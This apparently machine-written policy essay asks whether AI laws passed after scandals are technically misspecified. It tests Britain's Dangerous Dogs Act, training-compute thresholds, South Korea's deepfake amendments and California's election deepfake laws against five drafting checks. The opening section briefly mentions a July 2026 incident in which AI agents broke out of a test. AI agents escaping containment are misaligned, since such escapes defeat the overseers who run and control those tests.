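# Do AI Laws Drafted After a Scandal End Up Technically Misspecified?

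## What counts as a misspecified law, and how to test for one

Since 2020, legislatures in Asia, Europe and the United States have passed their first laws specifically for artificial intelligence. Many followed a public scandal, such as fake sexual images of schoolgirls, a faked video of a candidate, or the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Critics say that such laws define the technology badly, require proof of intent that no prosecutor can provide, or put the duty on the wrong party. Whether they are right, and whether scandal is the cause, matters now because members of the US Congress are drafting rules for the most capable AI models after a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test. Existing AI laws, some drafted quickly and others slowly, offer evidence of what drafting after a scandal tends to get wrong.

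### Five checks

A law is misspecified when its wording misses conduct it was meant to cover, covers conduct it was not meant to, or leaves courts and regulators unable to apply it. The fault has to be in the text, so a law is not misspecified merely because it is unwise or because nobody enforces it. Five checks can test whether a law meets this definition.

1. Does the law reach the conduct that prompted it? The simplest test is to run the facts of the original incident through the text and see whether anyone involved would have broken the law. A law that leaves out part of the harm is underinclusive.
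2. Does it catch conduct nobody was aiming at? A ban on fake political video that also covers satire is overinclusive. In the United States this kind of fault tends to surface in free-speech lawsuits, often soon after the law passes.
3. Can anyone prove the state of mind it requires? Some offences depend on what the accused knew or wanted, and evidence of that may not exist.
4. Does the duty fall on someone able to comply? The person a law names may lack the information or the control that compliance takes.
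5. Does any technical measure in it still track the danger? Drafters like things that officials can count, such as an engine's size or a drug's weight. The count stands in for a danger that is harder to observe, and over time the two can come apart.

Wider wording makes a law more likely to pass one of the first two checks but less likely to pass the other. Nearly every statute fails both in borderline cases, so the failures worth recording are those in central cases, above all when a law would not have covered the case that led to it.

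### A worked example: Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

By early 1991 a run of dog attacks on young children had alarmed the British press and public. According to Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson (*Dangerous dogs*, 2016), the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised action, and the government introduced a bill within four days of the latest attack. They quote the political scientist Christopher Hood, who called the resulting Act a synonym for "any unthinking reflex legislative response to media hype".

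Section 1 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans breeding, selling or giving away any dog "of the type known as the pit bull terrier", along with the Japanese tosa and any other type that ministers designate as bred for fighting. Owners may keep such a dog only under an exemption. Section 3 makes it an offence to let a dog of any type get dangerously out of control.

A gap in the law's reach showed within months. In November 1991, Baker told Parliament that section 1 could not cover rottweilers or dobermans because neither was a type bred for fighting (Hansard, 1991). The inquiry behind the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) looked at 468 London cases from 2015–16 in which police had seized a dog for being dangerously out of control. Pit bull terriers accounted for 19.3 per cent, and legal types for roughly four-fifths. The environment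 department, Defra, read the same figure as supporting section 1, because a fifth of the cases came from what it took to be a tiny population of dogs. The RSPCA, an animal charity, replied that nobody had counted the pit bulls, so nobody could say whether they were over-represented.

One expert assessor told the committee that, of 198 alleged pit bull types examined between 2007 and 2018, only 13 per cent were also involved in a charge of being out of control. The figures come from a single assessor's caseload, and how strongly they suggest overreach also depends on Parliament's aim. The section covers many harmless dogs if Parliament wanted fewer maulings, but it covers the intended dogs if Parliament wanted to rid Britain of fighting types. Arguments that a law is overinclusive often depend on which aim the critic assumes, and critics seldom state it.

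Proof gave prosecutors little trouble, because the Act makes the owner show that a dog is not of a banned type. Only a person who publishes an advertisement for a banned dog can plead ignorance. Denying everyone else that defence is one way to pass the state-of-mind check, but it is harsh, since an honest owner may have no means of knowing. Officials judge the type by a dog's looks and ignore parentage and DNA. The RSPCA described three litters born to banned dogs in its care. In two, no puppy grew up to be a banned type, and in the third, half did. Someone who buys a puppy therefore takes on a duty that depends on how the dog will look as an adult.

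The measure comes from a 1977 American breeders' standard, a 100-point scale with ten points for attitude and behaviour. Courts have found it workable. In *R (on the application of Dunne) v Knightsbridge Crown Court* (1993) the judges held that "type" was wider than "breed" and let courts use the standard as a guide. But police told the committee that breeders had diluted the old fighting lines until many dogs were "near types" outside the ban. Ministers added a fifth type, the XL Bully, at the end of 2023, a step that Weir's *Dangerous Dogs* (2024) calls reactive, like the original Act. Officials expected about 10,000 of these dogs. The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025) put the number of registrations above 50,000 and concluded that ministers had acted without adequate data. Defra conceded in its *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee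 report on XL Bullies* (2026) that its evidence had been limited, gave a figure of over 57,000, and defended the ban as a response to a rise in attacks.

A rise in dog attacks cannot show that the Act's wording was at fault, though it is a popular argument against the Act. Hospital admissions for dog attacks in England rose from 4,110 in 2005 to 7,461 in 2017, and the Commons committee took this as proof of failure. An official answered that nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the ban. The committee found this unconvincing, but the official was right on that point. The share of attacks by legal types and the spread of near types are better evidence of a fault in the wording.

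### What the checks involve when the subject is AI

An *intent standard* is the state of mind that a prosecutor or claimant must prove. Standards range from none at all, through carelessness, recklessness (ignoring a known risk) and knowledge, to purpose. If an offence requires a purpose of distributing a fake nude, a man who makes one of a colleague and keeps it on his phone is not guilty of it. If it requires an intent to harm, someone who posts such images for money or amusement can argue that he did not intend to harm the victim. Drafters have reasons to require more than proof of the act alone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required at least recklessness before a state may punish threats, so a statute that punishes speech with no mental element invites a constitutional challenge.

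Section 230, a US federal provision of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. It does not affect federal criminal law but overrides inconsistent state law, so it limits where a state can place a duty. The uploader of a fake may be anonymous or abroad, and the platform, which can take the image down, may invoke the immunity when a state orders it to. Congress can avoid this obstacle by writing an exception into the statute. The immunity covers information that comes from somebody else, and how far it protects a company whose own model generated the words or the image remains in dispute.

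The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate images made with face-swapping software. Statutes define it in different ways, and so do scholars. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 peer-reviewed papers, and checked by hand the 120 cases where the model's reasoning and its answer disagreed. They found no clear definition in 167 papers. Of the other 659, 94.7 per cent described deceptive uses and 16.7 per cent non-deceptive ones, with some describing both. The transfer of one person's identity onto another's image appeared in 95.3 per cent, and the alteration of a person's own picture in only 9.1 per cent.

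A drafter who adopted the majority view would have trouble with nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Such a tool arguably alters the victim's own picture, and the result can be labelled "fake", deceive nobody and still do the harm the victim reported to the police. A definition based on deception suits election video much better than sexual images, but the same word is often used for both.

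*Training compute.* Most laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, enough to occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

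Training compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and cutting it to avoid the law generally produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter that leads to closer evaluation. They warn that better algorithms would let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A fixed threshold can therefore miss new models that the law should cover, much as the 1991 list of dog types missed newer dogs.

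There is also disagreement about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and exclude fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model, because they estimate that it usually uses about 1 per cent of the total. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts both. Some developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning after the main run, which makes the excluded share much larger and weakens Heim and Koessler's reason for excluding it.

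### Why a crisis might produce bad law

The standard argument that crises produce bad statutes comes from corporate law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of its mandates: fully independent audit committees, limits on buying other services from one's auditor, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of accounts by executives. She found that legislators had missed or ignored published research suggesting that these mandates would do little for investors. The House passed its bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July, with elections approaching. Both chambers' bills had required disclosure of executive loans until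 a Senate amendment banned the loans outright, without floor debate.

Most of Romano's criticism concerns weak remedies, and Sarbanes-Oxley could be applied as written. Of the five checks, her complaint falls under reach, because the mandates had little to do with the causes of Enron's collapse. She explains this mismatch using the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which described how proposals get onto the legislative agenda. In Kingdon's account, a swing in public mood, a turnover of officials or a dramatic event opens a "policy window", and advocates who have had a proposal ready for years attach it to the problem of the day. The rules on auditors' other services had circulated since the 1970s. Romano's clearest example is the campaign finance law of 2002, which had been stalled until Enron's collapse revived it, although Enron's donations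 had nothing to do with the collapse.

Kingdon's account complicates the complaint about haste, because a bill that passes in three weeks may rest on a text developed over ten years. The risk is then that the old text fits the new event poorly, and a longer debate would expose this only if someone asked whether the two matched.

Defenders of Sarbanes-Oxley concede part of this. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, admits "uneven craftsmanship" and incomplete vetting, but holds that the Act appears to have improved corporate governance. The law professor John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School later reviewed more than 120 studies. According to The D&O Diary's summary, *Looking at the costs and benefits of SOX* (2014), they found that most of the dire consequences critics had predicted did not occur, but also found it hard to show that the Act had done good overall.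 Their own review, *SOX After Ten Years* (2014), reports that the Act remained largely intact, with significant changes to how regulators applied section 404, on companies' internal controls. Romano had objected that Congress froze into statute what stock exchanges and agencies could have revised, and the later history of section 404 suggests that a crisis law does less damage where someone can adjust it afterwards.

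### Separating scandal from speed

Scandal and haste affect lawmaking differently, though critics of crisis lawmaking usually treat them as one thing. A scandal determines which problem lawmakers target, because they write with one vivid case in mind. It also weakens those who would normally object, as Enron's fall weakened the business lobby. Haste leaves less time to find mistakes. Romano's history includes cases where the two occurred separately. The US securities laws of the 1930s followed years of Senate hearings, yet she judges that they addressed the wrong problem. She thinks no better of the Future Trading Act of 1921, which followed a collapse in farm prices without a scandal.

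The table sorts the AI cases along both lines. A law is "fast" if its final vote came less than a year after the scandal became public or, if there was no scandal, after the first bill on the subject.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Scandal** | South Korea's deepfake amendments of 2020 and 2024; California's 2024 election deepfake laws; bans on nudification tools after the Grok scandal; California's companion chatbot bills; US frontier AI bills after July 2026 (pending) | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
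| **No scandal** | Colorado's AI Act | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act |

Some of these placements are close. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, on nonconsensual intimate images, counts as slow because the final vote came about eighteen months after the school incidents that prompted it, though that is fast for Congress. The companion chatbot bills count as fast by a few weeks. SB 53 counts as slow only because its time is measured from a predecessor that the governor vetoed in 2024. The pending federal bills count as fast because their texts appeared within months of the incident.

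If haste causes misspecification, Colorado's law should have faults much like those of the laws in the cell above it. If scandal causes it, the TAKE IT DOWN Act should have similar faults even though it took longer to pass. Colorado's law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are each the only case in their cell, so either result would be only suggestive.

Uneven scrutiny also complicates every comparison of this kind. Laws made after scandals attract reporters, litigants and academics, so people find more of their faults. The Dangerous Dogs Act has drawn parliamentary inquiries and a small scholarly literature. The Dogs Act of 1871, still in force and still in use, has drawn far less attention, but that does not show it was better drafted. Similarly, a law against political deepfakes may be in court within days because public figures have reason to challenge it, while a reporting duty on a dozen AI companies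 can go years before any event triggers it.

Counting the faults found in each law would therefore make obscure laws look better drafted than they are. One precaution is to ask whether a careful reader could have found the fault in the text on the day of the final vote, since the answer does not depend on how many people later looked for faults. Another is to record separately as "untested" any provision that no court, regulator or real incident has yet tested.

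## South Korea's deepfake amendments of 2020 and 2024

South Korea has legislated against sexual deepfakes twice, each time soon after a scandal on the messaging service Telegram. The first law, passed in March 2020, punished people for making such images only if they intended to distribute them. The second, passed in September 2024, dropped that condition and added penalties for possessing or viewing the images. Legislators wrote the second law largely to fix the first, so comparing them gives some indication of the effects of a badly chosen intent standard.

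### The Nth Room case and the 2020 offence

The first scandal takes its name from Telegram chat rooms whose operators coerced women and girls into making sexual images and circulated them to members. According to a lawmaker's statement reported in Lee's *Kim Do-eup*, a petition about the rooms went to the National Assembly's January 2020 session, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee reviewed it in March. The deepfake offence followed on 24 March and took effect on 25 June. At the time, Cho and Song's *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns* presented the offence as a response to the case.

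The offence became Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. It covered anyone who edited, combined or altered a recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $37,500. The offence applied only if the maker acted "for the purpose of distribution", which included selling, lending, providing and public display.

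The definition of the image was sound because it did not mention artificial intelligence or require a convincing fake. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for Gyeonggi Province (Baek and Park, 2025), summarises Han Min-kyung's study of 124 first-instance judgments, which found that crude composites outnumbered sophisticated deepfakes. A definition that required realism or named a technology would have missed most of those cases.

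The offence fitted the Nth Room scandal badly because the victims appeared in real footage. A second package, passed in late April 2020, fitted better. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that it made possessing, buying, storing or watching images captured without consent a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. This rule covered only real footage. According to BizHanKook's *'Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content'*, legislators had discussed a matching rule for fabricated images but left it out. As a result, when South Korea made it a crime to watch secretly filmed videos of women in May 2020, people could still legally watch fabricated ones.

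### What the purpose requirement did to prosecutions

The 2020 amendment did not cover anyone who made a deepfake for private use or anyone who bought one. The lawyer Jeon Soo-yeon described these gaps in a paper for the Korean YWCA's *딥페이크 성폭력 사태 관련 한국교회 긴급토론회* (2024), an emergency forum held that September. She added that showing the image to a friend on one's own phone probably fell outside the listed forms of distribution.

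Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told BizHanKook that intent to distribute was hard to prove and that effective punishment was impossible while the law required it. The court record supports part of this. Han found that the intent requirement was decisive for guilt and that judges read it strictly. Yet courts acquitted only two of the 87 people indicted under Article 14-2 between June 2020 and June 2024. They sent 24 to prison and gave 34 suspended sentences.

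The most likely explanation is that weak cases never reached a judge. Cho Hye-min's study of 152 first-instance judgments, also in Baek and Park, supports this. In about 73 per cent of them, the offender had posted the image to a Telegram group, a website or a social media account, or had sent it to the victim or her acquaintances. Sharing the image gave prosecutors the proof of purpose they needed. People who had kept an image to themselves are mostly missing from the judgments, and nobody knows how many there were.

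Prosecutors could still prove a purpose of distribution without actual sharing. In mid-2024 a man used a Telegram bot to make eight videos with a woman's face and saved them to an external hard drive. A criminal court found that he intended to distribute them and sentenced him to five years, although there was no evidence that anyone else had seen them. Korean Law Demystified!'s *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough* (2026) reports that two civil courts then relied on that conviction and ordered him to pay damages of 8 million and 12 million won to two victims, for the anxiety of knowing that he could release the material at any time. The civil courts thus treated the existence of the images as harmful, whereas the 2020 offence applied only if somebody planned to share them.

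The law's wording was only one obstacle. In 2023 police suspended 38.2 per cent of investigations under Article 14-2, compared with 10.9 per cent for digital sex crimes generally. Police usually suspend a case when they cannot find the suspect, and a better intent standard would not help them identify who is behind an anonymous account on a foreign platform.

### From scandal to vote in a month

The second scandal grew over the summer of 2024. In May the press reported that two Seoul National University graduates had made and circulated about 2,000 sexual deepfakes. The 61 victims included 12 women from the university. In August a similar case emerged at Inha University, and on 25 August lists of schools with suspected victims spread online. According to Bartolozzi, Corsaro and Van Nguyen (2025), one Telegram channel had about 227,000 users.

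Members of the Assembly introduced 54 related bills between 27 August and 20 September. The Assembly passed the main one on 26 September, 32 days after the school lists appeared, by 241 votes to 0 with eight abstentions. It took effect on 16 October.

| Conduct | 2020 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual fake | Up to 5 years, only with a purpose of distribution | Up to 7 years, no purpose required |
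| Distributing it | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing it | No offence | Up to 3 years or a fine of 30 million won |

The amendment also made it a crime, with a minimum of one year in prison, to threaten someone with such an image.

The 2024 amendments were written in only a month, but hardly anything in them was new. Their penalties match those that the same Act had applied to real footage since May 2020. Two bills to punish possession of sexual deepfakes were introduced in 2021 and lapsed, and most of the 2024 bills repeated proposals that had expired with the previous Assembly. Anyone who compared the 2020 law's two provisions on images could therefore have seen its fault almost from the start. Some legislators tried to fix it, but the Assembly passed none of their bills until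 a second scandal made the matter urgent.

### The dispute over "knowingly"

On 25 September 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved a version of the amendment that punished people who "knowingly" possessed or viewed sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers from both main parties had added "knowingly" to protect people who acted unknowingly, according to a Yonhap report carried by LatestLY. Before the vote the next day, the opposition proposed deleting the word, and the Assembly agreed.

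The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reported that supporters of the word "knowingly" worried about people who store a file without realising what it is, while opponents said the word would clash with existing law and its terminology. The newspaper concluded that, after the word was deleted, a person could be punished for viewing a deepfake even without knowing that it was one. Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), published the same evening, still described the law as applying to people who acted knowingly.

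The newspaper's conclusion is almost certainly wrong. Under Article 13 of South Korea's Criminal Act, a person unaware of the facts that make up a crime is not punishable unless a statute specifically provides otherwise. The rule also applies to offences in other statutes, and the new paragraph makes no exception to it. Prosecutors must therefore prove intent with or without the word "knowingly", although Korean courts accept a weak form of intent, in which the accused saw that something might be the case and went ahead anyway.

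The opponents' point about terminology was reasonable. The parallel rule on real footage does not contain the word "knowingly". If only the deepfake rule had contained it, a defendant could have argued that the word required more than ordinary intent, such as certainty that the image was fake. A prosecutor in a case about real footage could have argued that the word's absence there meant knowledge was unnecessary. In September 2024, the law on child sexual exploitation material used the phrase "knowing that it is" for possession and viewing. The version that Baek and Park reprint, consulted in November 2025, no longer contains the phrase.

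Suppose a student posts an uncaptioned video to a group chat of forty classmates, and one of them opens it.

- If he has no idea what the file is, sees a classmate's face on a naked body and closes it, he lacked intent when he opened it. Article 13 protects him under either version of the text.
- If he then leaves the file on his phone, he now knows what he is storing, and the possession offence can apply from that point. Both versions reach him.
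- If the chat exists to swap fakes of classmates and he has seen several there, a court could infer that he expected another. The committee's version would have given his lawyer more room to argue that he did not actually know.
- If the fake is good and he takes it for commercial pornography, he is unaware that it is fabricated or that the woman shown did not agree. He has a defence under either version, provided that the court believes him.

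Deleting the word therefore changed little in principle. Any effect would mainly be in the third situation, where the viewer suspected but was not sure. This reading is based on the text and the general rule, not on a decided case. People do come across these images in such situations. In an Education Ministry survey of 2,145 secondary school students in November 2024, 4.7 per cent had seen a sexual deepfake. About one in ten of those had seen it because a friend showed it on a phone, and slightly fewer had seen it in a group chat with friends.

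Some academic criticism goes beyond the missing word. Jeong Kyung-hwan (2025), as summarised by Baek and Park, argues that the amended provisions should state more clearly what counts as a composite, whether the victim must be identifiable, and how to judge each person's intent when several people handle the same image. The viewing provision is the most exposed to this objection because it covers the most people and those least involved.

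### Cases and arrests before and after

Police figures rose steeply in 2024, but most of the rise came before the new law.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported to police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 |
| Suspects | 78 | 85 | 120 | 506 |
| Suspects aged under 20 | 51 | 52 | 91 | 411 |

The amendment had been in force for only nine days at the end of the period covered by the last column. *When adults too need protection* (The Star, 2024) reports that police launched a special crackdown on 28 August and had already made 387 arrests by late September. Publicity and police effort, applied to the old offence, therefore explain the increase better than the amendment does. This weakens the view that the wording of the 2020 law held enforcement back, although the old offence still did not cover people who only viewed or stored the images.

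The later figures are larger and harder to compare. Herald Business reported in 2026 that police had counted 1,553 deepfake cases in a year-long crackdown, whose results they announced in November 2025. That count also included child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake technology. Police arrested 3,557 suspects for online sexual offences of all kinds, nearly half of them teenagers. Longer maximum sentences may have less effect than legislators hoped when so many offenders are young. Of the 506 deepfake suspects in 2024, 78 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment.

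Other measures were meant to help find suspects. Police could already work undercover in digital sex crime cases with child victims, and in November 2024 the Assembly voted to extend this power to cases with adult victims, with 272 of 273 members in favour. Telegram, which had ignored Seoul's concerns for years, apologised in September 2024, according to *Seoul's bid to curb deepfakes may have scant impact* (2024). The communications regulator then set up a hotline with the company, while police opened a preliminary inquiry into whether Telegram had aided the crimes. The regulator's demands for the removal or blocking of sexual deepfakes rose from 7,187 in 2023 to 23,107 in 2024, but these figures cover online services generally and reveal little about Telegram's cooperation.

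### What the repair left open

Many victims are children, and the 2024 amendment has mattered more for them than its drafters may have expected. In her 2024 paper, Jeon assumed that the much harsher child protection law already covered making and possessing fakes of minors. In August 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) ruled that it covers only some of them. The court held that a composite with a real child's face is an image created by its maker, and that the child does not "appear" in it. Such an image can still count as exploitation material if it depicts sexual acts and the figure is clearly recognisable as a child, judging by all the circumstances. The two kinds of picture in the case did not qualify, including one that placed a girl's face on an unknown woman's naked body. The defendant was convicted under Article 14-2 instead of for producing exploitation material, which carries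 a sentence of at least five years.

In 2026 a court in Cheonan followed similar reasoning and acquitted a man who had paid 20,000 won for composites of underage celebrities. Prosecutors had charged him only under the child protection law. Buying the same images after 16 October 2024 would fall under the new possession offence in Article 14-2, which carries a maximum of three years in prison, whereas the child protection law carries a minimum of one year.

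Another gap is that Article 14-2 still refers to editing, combining or altering an existing recording of a person. Baek and Park warn that it does not cover an image that software generates without an original photograph, even if the result plainly depicts a particular woman. The 2020 drafters wrote for tools that needed a source picture, and the 2024 drafters kept that assumption when they removed the purpose requirement.

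## California's 2024 election deepfake laws

In September 2024, while South Korea's legislators were widening an offence that had been too narrow, California adopted two overly broad laws on political deepfakes. AB 2839 let voters, candidates and officials sue anyone who knowingly spread deceptive election media. AB 2655 required large online platforms to find and remove such media. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 fifteen days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and by the end of August 2025 he had ruled against both laws.

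### What the scandal changed

California's AB 730, passed in 2019, already barred fakes of a candidate within 60 days of an election unless they carried a prominent notice of the manipulation. Legislators introduced AB 2839 on 15 February 2024, and the Assembly passed it on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Elections* (2024). Three weeks before the bill was introduced, New Hampshire voters had received robocalls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice advised them not to vote in the presidential primary.

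The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024), an analysis for a 2 July hearing, describes a bill that already required malice and had a ban running from 120 days before an election to, in some cases, 60 days after it.

The scandal began on 26 July, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It used a synthetic copy of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire" and attribute her candidacy to Biden's "senility". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X, which he owns, without saying it was one. According to Kohls's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, Newsom soon denounced the video on X and endorsed laws that would restrict such videos. The Senate passed AB 2839 on 29 August, and Newsom signed both bills on 17 September.

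Before AB 2839 reached the governor, legislators added an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote and brings a law into force at once. The July analysis had listed the bill as non-urgent, and without the clause it would not have taken effect before the November election. Legislators also narrowed the exemption for satire and parody. In April, the Assembly Elections Committee's *AB 2839* (2024) had described an outright exemption, but the final text exempted only parody that carried a prescribed label.

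Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute also say that the legislature worked with Newsom's office to remove the outright exemption. They give no date, so the change may have come before the video. The scandal therefore explains the law's timing and possibly its parody clause, but the committee had analysed the basic design more than three weeks before Kohls posted the video.

### What the laws prohibited

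The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) defined "materially deceptive content" as audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or modified by digital means, so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The definition excluded small edits, such as a change of brightness. It did not require the use of AI, which was sensible because ordinary editing software can also make a candidate appear to say something they never said.

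The ban covered false portrayals of candidates, elected officials, elections officials, and voting machines and sites. A fake of a candidate broke the law if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of elections officials or equipment broke the law if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result.

AB 2839 also required "malice", which meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. American courts developed that standard for libel suits by public officials, where it protects newspapers that make honest mistakes. It does not protect a satirist, because anyone who scripts lines for a fake Harris knows that she never spoke them. The 2019 law also required the distributor to intend to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, according to the Governor of California's *Governor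 Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026).

Nearly everyone who made a fake would satisfy AB 2839's mental element, whereas South Korea's 2020 offence had the opposite weakness.

The table compares the two laws with AB 502, a rewrite of AB 2839 that Newsom signed in September 2026. The text of the rewrite comes from GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026).

| | AB 730 (2019) | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
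|---|---|---|---|
| Window for fakes of candidates | 60 days before an election | 120 days before | 30 days before |
| State of mind | Malice, plus intent to injure or deceive | Malice | Malice |
| Who may sue | The candidate depicted | Anyone who saw or heard the fake; candidates; campaign committees; elections officials | The person depicted; candidates; campaign committees; elections officials |
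| Harris video inside the window when posted? | No | Yes, by 18 days | No |

AB 2839 required a parody that met the definition to carry the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The text had to stay on screen for the whole video and be at least as large as the largest other text in it. An audio-only parody needed a spoken notice at the start and the end, and also every two minutes in between if it ran longer than two minutes.

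AB 2839 imposed no liability on social networks, but AB 2655 imposed duties on them. The Senate Judiciary Committee said platforms would have to block deceptive election content, label some other content and give users a way to report it. These duties were due to start on 1 January 2025 and applied during set periods around elections.

### Running two cases through the text

Kohls's video fell within the period AB 2839 covered, and he knew that the voice was fake. Whether the law applied therefore depended mostly on how a reasonable person would understand the video. If that person would have recognised the joke, the video was not "materially deceptive" and needed no label. If that person might have taken it for a real advertisement, it needed a label that Mendez found would have filled the screen. A satirist had to guess the answer before posting, and anyone who saw the video could sue over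 a wrong guess. Kohls's lawyers report that the state could not tell the court whether the video broke the law. Newsom had denounced this video when he endorsed the legislation, so the text failed to settle the central case.

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly reposting a labelled parody without its label, but Section 230 protects both online services and their users when they pass on somebody else's material. Musk could have defended his share by arguing that the federal law overrode the state one.

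The text of AB 2839 also fit one of the legislature's own examples badly. In its findings, the legislature warned of a robocall in the governor's voice telling millions of Californians that their voting site had moved. Such a call, made to voters at random, might harm no particular candidate, and it might cost people their votes without making anyone doubt the result. A defendant could therefore have argued that the law did not apply. The 2026 rewrite covers this case better because it includes content material to public confidence in an election's "process or outcome".

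### Strict scrutiny and the ruling on AB 2839

Kohls's lawyers filed suit minutes after Newsom signed the bills. They brought a facial challenge, which attacks a statute as a whole rather than only its use against one person. Mendez granted a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024, writing that most of AB 2839 "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

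American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would be as effective. A statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals. Defamation and fraud are unprotected, but each involves more than a false statement. AB 2839 required no actual harm, and Mendez objected that it punished any convincing fake that might affect a candidate's "amorphous" electoral prospects, even one that left the candidate's reputation intact.

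Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. The state lost because a law fails strict scrutiny if it suppresses more speech than its aim requires, and he saw several less restrictive ways to protect elections. People could answer a fake with the truth, as Newsom had done when he denounced the Harris video. Victims could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. A smaller label might also have sufficed, and Mendez wrote that labelling rules could survive if the legislature tailored them narrowly enough.

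Mendez's final judgment on AB 2839, issued on 29 August 2025, went further. According to the headnotes to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, and neither the defamation exception nor the fraud exception saved it. Mendez also found the law too vague and objected that it "deputized" people whom a fake had not injured. California had argued that the law required labels and censored nobody, but he answered that a compulsory label would "kill the joke" and was itself an undue burden. He declined to strike down only the invalid parts.

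### Why AB 2655 fell on other grounds

A federal court blocked AB 2655 without ruling on free speech. At a hearing on 5 August 2025, Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the law, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) followed at the end of the month. X had argued that the law treated platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. Legal Newsline reported that the ruling protected the two platforms that had sued, X and the video site Rumble. The state had separately agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce the law.

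The state appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. The plaintiffs answered in March. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, argues that the statute intrudes on platforms' editorial decisions and counts eleven outside briefs supporting its side. In a separate brief, Kohls, Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. They say California never proved that the content the law targets had deceived a single voter, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

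### Minnesota's law, still in force

Minnesota passed its own election deepfake law in 2023, without a comparable scandal. As amended in 2024, the law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake, knowingly or with reckless disregard, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting has begun. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it ten days after the California laws were signed. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the ban in February 2026 because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask.

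X also sued Minnesota. In July 2025 the trial court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead. That December Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim because X had not shown that the law threatened it, and so lacked standing. The company had offered no evidence that it ever spreads deepfakes to hurt a candidate or sway a vote. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her description of X as "agnostic about a user's motivation". X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution.

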